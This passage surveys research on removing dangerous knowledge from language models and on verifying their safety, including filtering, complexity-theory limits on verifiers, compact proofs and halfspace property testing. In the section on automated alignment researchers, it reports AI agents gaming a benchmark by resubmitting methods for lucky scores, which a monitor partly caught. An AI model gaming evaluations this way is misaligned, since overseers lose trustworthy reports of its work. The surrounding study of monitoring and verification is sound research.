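The third route is to remove the unwanted documents and train a new model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. It either removed every document that contained at least two of them or passed those documents to a small classifier for review. Even the version that used the most computation added only 0.83% to the computation for training. For a developer who has not yet trained the model, that is almost all the extra computation needed. A developer who wants to repair an existing model also has to train again, which brings the total to about 101% of the original training computation.

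On two versions of the WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and 36%, while the filtered models scored 34–37% and 24–27%. The filtered models' average score on general tests stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text from the removed domain, over ten times what the suppression methods withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid suppression but had no such effect on the filtered models.

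Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering prevents more learning as models grow. They used medicine as the unwanted subject, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtered either single tokens or whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

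Filtering had a much smaller advantage over suppression when the models were trained directly on medical papers. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a suppressed model did, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

In a similar experiment, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that a document-filtered model with a billion parameters caught up after only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. Suppression after training raised this to 0.15 million. They then tried suppression during training, with one step on the removed documents for every 50 ordinary steps. This added about 2% more steps and raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as much as filtering alone. For a model a ninth of the size, the same approach gave only a threefold improvement. But 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of what the larger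 model was trained on, and every method they tried failed within the budget of their tests.

The gap between 0.10 million and 305 million tokens probably comes largely from what each test counts as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model answered specialised questions correctly. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers on average, and this score is likely to improve quickly once the model picks up the papers' vocabulary and style. Their unfiltered model was also much smaller and had seen far less text, so it was easier to match.

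| Repair | Parameters | Training needed, compared with training from scratch | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression (Lee and colleagues) | 100 million | about 0.1% or less | relearned much faster than a clean model |
| Distillation, strongest settings (Lee and colleagues) | 100 and 300 million | 60–80% of the steps | similar to a clean model over 500 steps |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | about 101% | withstood 305 million tokens |
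| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | about 100%, plus the filter | caught up after 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering and suppression during training (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | about 102%, plus the filter | caught up after 2.09 million tokens |

Although the filter was durable, the models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding suppression helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that their tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave in the worst case.

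Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for dispositions. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity, unlike virology, doesn't depend on precise facts found in a few documents. If they are right, filtering may not do much to prevent flattery or deception either.

Removing training data may reduce a model's general ability more as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters meant to improve quality, not safety, and finds that with enough computation, training on unfiltered data works best. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that keeps the unwanted documents but steers what the model learns from them into designated parameters, which the developer can later delete. When some documents are mislabeled, this method removes more of the unwanted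 knowledge than filtering does for the same loss of general ability. But the developer has to choose it before training, so it can't repair an existing model.

### Failures that a benchmark can measure

Repair is much cheaper when the developer only needs a better score on a known test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one GPU. For each failure, five agents worked for up to 48 hours and together produced about 150 methods, which required about 75 GPU-hours of training. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, or less than $1,000 per failure for all five.

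For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. However, the humans could submit only one version of each idea and could not improve it after seeing the results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced flattery and political bias with little human help.

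Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 developed a set of 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Published training methods for open models have used 300,000 or more human or machine judgments about which of two answers is better.

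These scores are estimates for particular distributions of prompts, so they don't show that a failure is absent on other prompts. The agents also could not work on a failure that nobody had written a test for. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked general ability only in mathematics, academic knowledge and following instructions, so the repairs may have damaged something else. They also warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would make each test slow and expensive.

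The agents sometimes cheated, usually by resubmitting the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. A monitor found this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those became a reported result. Such errors are harder to catch when there is no benchmark and people have to judge the research themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research of this kind could contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The developers would then release a misaligned model, confident that they had aligned it.

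## Checking every input, from outside and from the weights

The tests in the last section estimate how often a model fails on chosen prompts. The bank wants a guarantee that no possible transfer will make its repaired model give an unsafe answer. If the bank can only query the model, it needs almost as many queries as it would to check every input. If it uses far fewer, it has to accept that a few inputs may be unsafe. The bank can check all inputs at once by reading the weights, but only for some networks.

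### Searching for one unsafe input

Suppose a checker can query the model on any of N inputs and recognise an unsafe answer. It needs at least (1 − 2β)N queries to accept every model that is safe on all inputs and reject every model that is unsafe on even one, with an error probability of at most β in each case. The proof uses a model that is unsafe on a single input chosen at random.

1. Run the checker on a model that is safe everywhere. It makes at most q queries, sees only safe answers, and accepts with probability at least 1 − β.
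2. Pick one of the N inputs at random and make the model's answer there unsafe.
3. The checker behaves exactly as before unless it happens to query that input. Safe answers elsewhere give no hint of where it is, so the chance of querying it is at most q/N.
4. The checker therefore accepts the unsafe model with probability at least 1 − β − q/N. This must be no more than β, so q is at least (1 − 2β)N.

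Twenty yes-or-no facts give 1,048,576 possible inputs, and β = 0.05 requires at least about 944,000 queries. Querying a random 95% of the inputs, or about 996,000, is enough, so the lower bound can't be raised much. With the bank's forty facts, the minimum is about 990 billion queries, which take roughly 33,000 times as much computation as retraining.

The proof covers checkers that make random choices and pick each query based on earlier answers. It assumes that the model could be unsafe on any single input, a condition that even very simple models meet. Suppose the model must refuse every transfer from a closed account. A linear rule could give one point for each fact that matches a secret pattern and approve only transfers that score all forty points. There is one such rule for each of the 1.1 trillion patterns, and a checker that can only query the model must happen to try the right pattern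 to find the unsafe approval.

Linear rules over forty facts have a VC dimension of 41, so a few thousand labelled samples are enough to learn one to within 1% error. Checking every input takes far more queries because it has to rule out even a single error. A learner that never found the secret pattern would still have a very low error rate.

### Tolerating a small fraction of unsafe inputs

Suppose the bank instead wants to reject models that are unsafe on more than a fraction η of inputs from a known distribution. The clerk's test of 59 transfers works here too. If the bank draws m inputs and accepts the model only when every answer is safe, a model that should be rejected passes with probability at most (1 − η)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−ηm). It is therefore enough to draw

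m = ln(1/β)/η

samples. For η = one in a million and β = 0.05, that is about 3 million, whatever N is. For the model with forty facts, this takes about a tenth of the computation of retraining. For the model with twenty facts, an exhaustive check needs only a third as many queries and promises more.

Choosing the queries cleverly wouldn't help much. If the inputs hidden in the proof above are a random set with a total share of η, each query finds one with probability η, so any checker needs at least (1 − 2β)/η queries, or 900,000 with the same numbers.

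Under the weaker guarantee, if all 2⁴⁰ transfers are equally likely, a model that meets the standard may still be unsafe on about 1.1 million of them. Honest customers who make 10 million transfers a year could trigger ten unsafe answers annually, and a contractor who knows one of the unsafe inputs can use it every time. As before, the guarantee holds only for the distribution the bank sampled from.

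The test can also reject a model that meets the standard. If a model is unsafe on one input in 10 million, a sample of 3 million inputs has about a 26% chance of including an unsafe one. This is acceptable for a property tester, which may accept or reject any model whose fraction of unsafe inputs is between 0 and η.

### What the weights add

The linear rule with the secret pattern is easy to check for anyone who can read its weights. For each fact, the checker takes the answer that adds more to the score. The sum is the highest score any transfer can reach. Here it is forty, which is enough for approval, so the model is unsafe. If the rule required forty-one points, the same forty additions would prove that it refuses every transfer.

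Many neural networks are linear in pieces. A ReLU unit, one of the most common building blocks, outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly check whether any allowed input with that pattern gives an unsafe output. With h units there are at most 2ʰ patterns to try. Twenty units need at most about a million linear programs, even if the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them, but three hundred units could need more than 10⁹⁰.

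No method avoids this growth for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a specified output is NP-complete. Anyone shown the right input can quickly verify a "yes" answer, and a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly.

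The idea is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The network takes one number between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables and computes

output = (sum over variables of |x − ½|) − (sum over clauses of the clause's shortfall).

For each variable x, two ReLU units compute |x − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. One more unit per clause computes that clause's shortfall. For "A or B or not C" it is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The output adds up the |x − ½| terms for all n variables and subtracts the shortfalls, so it reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 600 units,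 and proving that its output never reaches 50 means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

An earlier proof used a component that was supposed to accept only inputs near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it also accepts everything in between. Their corrected proof also shows that the problem stays hard when the network has a single hidden layer, or when all its weights come from a set of three values. The problem becomes easy if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

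An unsafe input, like a security hole, is easy to confirm once someone has found it. But no known kind of safety proof is always short, and if one existed, it would disprove another widely held belief in complexity theory, that NP and coNP differ.

### Models that can run any program

Some architectures are even harder to check. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can carry out any program if they have unlimited precision or unlimited room to write out intermediate steps. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether what an arbitrary program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Checking such transformers for a safety property is therefore undecidable.

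Real models have limited memory and limited space for text, so the problem is decidable for them in principle, but checking every input is impractical. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that an algorithm can decide the safety of one fixed finite system, though perhaps not in any feasible time, while no algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems at once. The bank's problem is the first kind, since it needs an answer only for the model it has.

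Großmann (2026) collects several recent hardness results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. One concerns a restricted type of transformer in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. Checking even simple properties of these models is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the model's description. No polynomial-time method can therefore check every such model, whether or not P = NP.

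### Can a verifier be sound, general and fast?

Agarwal (2026) claims more broadly, in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure certifies only aligned systems. A general one certifies every aligned system, and its certificate covers all possible inputs. A tractable one runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties, and gives three arguments that it can't have all three.

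The computational argument is that a sound and general verifier would solve the NP-hard and undecidable problems described above. This is correct, provided that P and NP differ, but only if the verifier must certify *every* aligned system. Without that requirement, a verifier that rejects everything is sound, covers all inputs and takes no time. Less trivial verifiers certify some safe systems and return "unknown" for the rest, and the argument doesn't limit how many of the systems people build they could certify.

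Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs. In the representational argument, Agarwal uses this fact to argue that a sound verifier must give both versions the same verdict, although one may be aligned and the other not. But two networks with the same output on every input also behave identically in every new situation. The evidence Agarwal cites is about models that agree on their training data and differ elsewhere. One example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was in training, rather than to the coin.

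This argument also never uses the limit on running time. If it worked, no verifier could be both sound and general, however long it ran, but Agarwal says elsewhere in the paper that a verifier can be both. The main theorem's conditions also contradict each other, because one requires alignment to depend only on what a network computes and another requires it to differ between networks that compute the same thing.

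The informational argument is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those and differ on another. This holds for a verifier that only queries the model, for much the same reason as in the hidden-input proof, but not for one that reads the weights. For the linear rule, forty additions cover all 1.1 trillion transfers without testing any of them.

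So only the computational argument holds up, and it applies only to verifiers that are not allowed to answer "unknown". Agarwal accepts that weaker guarantees are still possible, such as certificates for a limited region of inputs and statistical bounds on the failure rate.

### Fast checks that sometimes give no answer

Großmann cites Agarwal's result but adds that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to check. The networks in Sälzer and Lange's proof encode logic puzzles, and the proof gives no reason to think that training often produces similar ones. If none of a network's ReLU units switches on or off within the region of interest, the network is linear there and a single linear program is enough to check it.

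For less convenient networks, verifiers often use relaxations, which replace each unit with a simpler description that allows every value the unit could take and some that it couldn't. In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) explain that complete verifiers are always right but take exponential time on some networks, while relaxations take polynomial time but can fail to certify a safe network. Relaxations still never certify an unsafe one.

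Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and its output must stay below 1.5. The output equals |x|, which is never more than 1, so the network is safe. A verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that each can reach 1, adds these bounds to get 2, and can't certify the network. A better relaxation bounds the units from above by the straight lines (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, so the verifier can certify the network. In deep networks, even good relaxations tend to loosen from layer to layer.

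Another way to save time is to check only part of the model. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, do this for guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's prompts for harmful content. They check only the last step, where the classifier computes a linear score from its internal activations. They draw a box around the activations produced by 10,000 toxic prompts and find the lowest score inside it. As with the linear rule, this takes one pass over the coordinates.

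Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, and every box they drew for each one contained points that the classifier would treat as harmless. They can't turn these points back into text, so it is hard to know how worrying this is. There may be no prompts that produce them. Even if the largest classifier had passed the check, the result would not have meant much, because a single box drawn for it contained only 23% of the toxic prompts held back for testing.

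### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

A verifier can be more selective about what it simplifies if someone has worked out how the model gets its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

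Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used this simple mechanism to write 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each giving a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
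|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the model splits into separate paths, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | attention also rises steadily with the size of the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding bounds | the same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the exhaustive check. It examines only inputs with at most three different numbers. This is enough because of how attention averages its inputs, which guarantees that a model correct on the relevant ones is also correct on the others. The sub-cubic proof reduces the computation by another factor of 16 by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for them.

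The last two rows differ because of how the proof combines bounds. Suppose one part of the model adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Gross and colleagues close most of this gap by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking the lowest values.

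None of the shorter proofs shows that a model is right on every input. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved and counts them all as errors. For measuring accuracy alone, a random sample would work better. With 10,000 random inputs and the few errors these models usually make, the lower bound on accuracy would be above 99.8% at 95% confidence. A compact proof, however, has no probability of error, and it proves the answer right on each input it counts as correct, including rare ones that a sample would miss.

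Gross and colleagues also found that shorter proofs tended to leave less of the model unexplained, and that among proofs of similar length, guaranteed accuracy was higher for models that matched the explanation more closely. They are cautious about both results, which come from one toy task.

Proofs for larger models are difficult mainly because small unexplained errors build up. When Gross and colleagues simplified a product of four matrices as a whole, the error was small. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

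*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula that shows why depth makes this worse. The error after each layer is at most the error before it times a constant, plus the new error the layer adds. If the constant is 2 and each layer adds 0.001, the bound exceeds 1,000 after twenty layers, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

The same paper also tries to automate these proofs, which people have had to write by hand for each model. It uses a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a network's activity at many layers as a combination of shared features. A general recipe then turns the crosscoder into a proof. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives a meaningful bound for a single layer but not for the whole model.

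Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total effect on a typical neuron. Penalising the overlap during training raised that share to 60%, and the crosscoder described the network almost as accurately. Further progress seems possible, but the models that banks and hospitals use are far larger than this one.

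Other researchers try to prove explanations correct for a limited region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses network verifiers to find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, that provably agrees with the whole model across a continuous region. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most of it, from one observed input to a bounded set of inputs around it.

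### Using one proof for many inputs

Most verifiers prove properties of small regions, so a developer may need many proofs. An attacker who can change any three pixels of a single 28-by-28 image has about 80 million sets of pixels to choose from. It would help if verifiers could reuse part of the proof for one region in the proof for the next.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies one way of doing this. A verifier pushes a box of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. If it proves that every set of values inside a certain box at the second layer leads to the right answer, it can keep that box as a template. If the values for a later region fall inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

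In a network with seven equally slow layers, a match at the second layer saves five sevenths of the work. Even if every region matched and comparing boxes took no time, the speedup would be only 3.5. If 60% of regions match and making and comparing templates adds 10% to the work, the speedup is about 1.5. A template at a later layer saves less, and one that seldom matches makes the verifier slower than it would be without templates.

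A template also has to be large enough to contain many regions but small enough for the proof to succeed. A ReLU unit is *stable* for a region if it stays on throughout the region or stays off throughout it. Unstable units are the main source of looseness in the bounds, and a unit that is unstable for a region is also unstable for any template containing that region. If ten regions each have twenty unstable units in a layer of 200, with no overlap, then all 200 units are unstable for a template containing all ten regions, and the proof will probably fail.

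Das and colleagues found that the share of units that are stable across all the regions varies widely between networks, and that templates are unlikely to help where that share is low. Their tool, FastCert, uses a few trial regions to predict whether to use templates and where to put them. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the existing template method. Proof sharing of this kind is useful to someone who already has thousands of regions to check, but it falls far short of extending a check of some regions to every input.

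### Bounds for one prompt at a time

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, so checking a single prompt means finding how likely an unsafe response is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of possible responses to compute guaranteed limits on this probability, given a fixed rule for which responses are acceptable.

1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1.
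2. Take the most probable response that is still unresolved. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add each continuation to the tree. If it is complete, check it against the rule.
3. Repeat until every unresolved response has a probability below some tolerance, or until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the complete responses that follow the rule have a total probability of 70%, those that break it have 12%, and the remaining 18% is unresolved. The chance of an acceptable response is then between 70% and 88%. These limits are valid whenever the method stops, and they get closer together the longer it runs.

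Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model than theirs. Every such method has to extend all the incomplete responses whose probability is above the tolerance, and theirs extends no others. The probabilities of incomplete responses of the same length add up to at most 1, so at a tolerance of 0.001 the method extends fewer than 1,000 of each length. For responses of up to 32 tokens, it therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, however large the vocabulary is.

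This limits the work but doesn't guarantee a useful result. If a model chooses each token with an average probability of 0.9, a 500-token response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Almost every response of that length falls below any practical tolerance, so the method provides almost no information. Wadhwa and colleagues limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, and name longer responses as the next problem to solve.

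They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. They called a prompt *risky* if the chance of an unacceptable response was above 10%, and *safe* otherwise. On 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the method proved that 281 were risky for Google's Gemma-3-12B, using about 600 model runs per prompt. A method based on random sampling proved this for only 52, using about 2,200 runs per prompt. On the code task, 40% to 54% of prompts stayed undecided, depending on the model.

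The comparison makes sampling look worse than it usually is, because Wadhwa and colleagues require the same certainty from the sampler as from the tree, so it has to add up the exact probabilities of the different responses it draws. Someone who accepts a small chance of error can count the toxic responses instead. If the true rate were 10% or less, six or more of ten sampled responses would be toxic at most about once in 6,800 attempts. Sampling ten responses of 32 tokens takes 320 runs. The tree is more valuable when the developer can't accept any chance of error or wants to show that a prompt is safe.

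The certainty applies to one prompt. To cover a whole distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew a random sample from it, so the result is statistical. For example, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their email distribution are risky for each of the five models. They also sampled the reasoning that two models write before answering. When that reasoning contained a draft of secure code, the final answer was still provably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other.

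Showing that risky prompts are rare takes many more samples. Even if the method had proved all 300 prompts safe, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of the distribution is risky. To lower that limit to one in a million, it would again need 3 million samples, all proved safe. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 300 prompts in about 25 minutes, so 3 million would take about 174 days on the same hardware, and a "safe" prompt could still produce an unacceptable response one time in ten.

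## When testing a property costs as much as learning the model

Anyone who can read a linear rule's weights can find its highest possible score by adding a few numbers. But suppose the bank buys a model from a supplier who keeps the weights secret and says only that the model is a linear rule. The bank may want to confirm this, for example because it has promised customers that every fact about a transfer counts for a fixed number of points. No single answer from the model can settle the question, and property testing is the study of how many answers it takes to settle such questions approximately.

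### What a property tester promises

A *property* is a set of functions, such as all linear rules. A linear yes-or-no rule, which compares a weighted sum of the facts with a threshold, is called a *halfspace*.

The distance between two models is the probability that they disagree on an input from the distribution D. A model's distance from a property is its distance from the nearest model that has the property. A property tester must

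- accept any model that has the property, with probability at least 1 − β (completeness), and
- reject any model at distance more than η from the property, with probability at least 1 − β (soundness).

It may do either with a model in between.

The bank's rule about three warning signs is a halfspace, because it gives each sign one point and refuses at two. The model with the backdoor is not a halfspace, because no weights can make it refuse at exactly two signs but approve at zero and three. Correcting the last row of the table would make it one, so its distance from the property is only 0.1%, and a tester with η = 1% may accept it.

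At the branch where a fifth of transfers have all three signs, the distance is about 2.3%, not 20%, if the other rows keep their proportions. The nearest halfspace there refuses only small transfers abroad from new accounts and, like the model, approves transfers with all three signs. So a model can be close to having the property but far from the rule the bank intended.

A tester has *one-sided error* if it never rejects a model that has the property, and *two-sided error* if it can wrongly reject and wrongly accept. Some testers can query the model on inputs they choose. Others get only samples, which here are random inputs from D paired with the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. An auditor who has only a log of past decisions is limited to samples.

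### Testing by learning

In 1998, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron pointed out that anyone who can learn a class of models can also test for it. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes this reduction of testing to learning in two steps.

1. Run a *proper* learner, which always returns a member of the class, with its error tolerance set to η/2. Call the result h.
2. Compare h with the model on about 1/η fresh samples, and accept if they disagree on clearly fewer than a fraction η.

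If the model has the property, h disagrees with it on at most η/2 of inputs. If the model is further than η from the property, it is further than η from every member of the class, including h, however badly the learner did. With η = 1%, 5,000 fresh samples are enough for the second step. The expected number of disagreements is at most 25 if the model has the property and at least 50 if it is further than η from it, and a cut-off of 37 gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time.

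Testing therefore never takes many more samples than proper learning, and it can take far fewer. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) repeats an example from the 1998 paper that fits the requirement to refuse every transfer from a closed account. This property allows any answers for open accounts. With forty facts, its VC dimension is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, and learning such a model requires seeing most of the table. But a test like the clerk's, which rejects the model only if a sample breaks the rule, needs 299 samples for η = 1% and β = 5%.

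### Halfspaces have no cheap test

One reason for the interest in testing was model selection. If a test were much cheaper than learning, an engineer could find out whether a linear rule fits some data before paying to train one. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, prove that no such test exists when the distribution is unknown and the tester has only samples. The number of samples it needs is of order

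(n + ln(1/β)) / η,

and learning a halfspace takes the same order. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, both tasks take of order a million samples. Reducing β from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1,100, leaving out constants.

The simplest tester already achieves this. It accepts if some halfspace agrees with every sample and rejects otherwise, so it has one-sided error. The analysis uses Kirchberger's theorem: if no halfspace fits a finite set of labelled points, then there is a subset of at most n + 2 of them that no halfspace fits. In the plane, this subset has at most four points.

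This tester can need at least n + 2 samples before it rejects anything, because halfspaces can label n + 1 points in general position in every way. A tester that used fewer samples would have to reject some models without finding a contradiction, so it would sometimes be wrong. Allowing such errors does reduce the number of samples needed for some classes, such as the functions that output yes on at most k inputs. Learning these functions takes on the order of k samples, as does testing with one-sided error, but a tester with two-sided error needs only about k/log k. It uses statistical methods that estimate how many different values a distribution has before all of them have appeared in the sample.

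Blais and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound of order n/(η log n) for halfspaces. That bound left room for a similar trick, which could have saved a factor of about nine at n = 10,000, but the new theorem rules it out.

### How random labels can pass for real ones

The proof uses a construction that Chen and colleagues call a lock and key. It produces samples whose labels follow a halfspace and samples whose labels are coin tosses, and no one can tell the two kinds apart with far fewer than n samples.

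The key, a, is a list of n secret numbers, each chosen at random between 0 and n³. An input starts with n random signs x, each +1 or −1. To produce a sample, choose a random label b, also +1 or −1, and calculate

⌊a·x⌋ + b,

where a·x is the sum of the key's numbers with the signs in x, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Then write this whole number in binary at the end of the input. About 10 log n digits are enough.

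For example, let n = 2, with the key (5.3, 2.1) and the signs (+1, −1). Then a·x = 3.2, which rounds down to 3. The stored number is 4 if the label is +1 and 2 if it is −1. Anyone with the key can subtract 3.2 from the stored number and get 0.8 or −1.2, whose sign is the label. This difference is a weighted sum of the signs and digits in the input, so the labels follow a halfspace.

In the fake version, the stored number encodes a second random label, b′, and the sample has an unrelated label, b. No halfspace comes close to fitting these labels. But without the key, nobody can tell that the stored number encodes b′ instead of b. For example, a stored 4 means +1 under the key (5.3, 2.1). Under the key (6.3, 1.1), a·x is 5.2, which rounds down to 5, so a stored 4 means −1.

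The same thing works for many samples at once. Given m samples with labels bᵢ and hidden labels bᵢ′, look for a change Δ to the key such that

xᵢ·Δ = bᵢ − bᵢ′ for every i.

These are m equations in n unknowns, and if m is well below n, they almost certainly have a solution. The right-hand sides are −2, 0 or 2, and adding a whole number doesn't interfere with rounding, so

⌊(a + Δ)·xᵢ⌋ + bᵢ′ = ⌊a·xᵢ⌋ + bᵢ.

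The real version with key a and the fake version with key a + Δ therefore produce identical samples. The shortest solution changes each number in the key by at most a constant, which is tiny compared with n³. So the new key is just as random as the old one, except in the rare case that one of its numbers falls outside the range. This argument is a coupling, which pairs the random outcomes of one process with those of another. Almost every pair here matches, so a tester can barely do better than guessing.

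Dilution then gives the factor of 1/η. Suppose a single dummy input has probability 1 − η and always has the same answer. Only a fraction η of the samples are informative, so getting n informative samples takes n/η draws.

Chen and colleagues found this proof by asking ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to brainstorm and then pursue its most promising idea, with a few more rounds to correct mistakes. When another member of the group tried the same process, the model found a different and more tedious proof. An appendix gives a proof that people found, which works only for real-valued inputs. It compares points from a Gaussian distribution with points from the same distribution confined to a thin slab on one side of a random hyperplane. At n = 10,000, the slab is 0.1 thick, and telling the two distributions apart still takes on the order of n points.

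### The same property under a known distribution

The lock works only with a strange distribution, in which the last few digits depend on everything before them through a secret. If the tester knows that the inputs come from a standard Gaussian, the number of queries it needs doesn't depend on n. Even if it can't make queries and has only samples, it needs only about √n of them.

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* that earlier testers with these costs use one statistic. It is the average of f(x)·f(y)·(x·y), where x and y are independent random inputs and f(x) is the model's answer to x, +1 for yes or −1 for no. The statistic measures how far apart the centres of the "yes" inputs and the "no" inputs are. Among all functions that say yes equally often, halfspaces have the centres that are furthest apart. If the function says yes half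 the time, the maximum value of the statistic is 2/π, or about 0.64. A function at distance η from every halfspace falls short of the maximum by at least an amount of order η².

An estimate from one pair of samples has a standard deviation of about √n. But m samples contain about m²/2 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the standard deviation to about √(2n)/m. This becomes small once m is well above √n, which takes far fewer samples than learning the halfspace.

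These bounds treat η as a constant, but the number of samples the test needs depends heavily on it. With n = 10,000, roughly 20,000 samples reduce the total noise to 0.01, which is about the size of the shortfall at η = 0.1. Learning at that η takes of order 100,000 samples. At η = 0.01, however, the shortfall can be as small as about 0.0001, and this test would need more than 90 million samples. Learning takes of order a million, so the tester should learn the halfspace instead. Knowing the distribution saves samples in this way only when n is large enough for the tolerance.

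The saving also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) extends the √n result from Gaussians to any distribution that is the same in every direction. But if the Gaussian may be stretched even slightly in an unknown direction, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed rises to at least order n^(2/3) for small enough η. The stretch moves the two centres further apart, and random errors near the boundary bring them back to where a true halfspace would put them. Detecting the stretch itself takes on the order of n samples.

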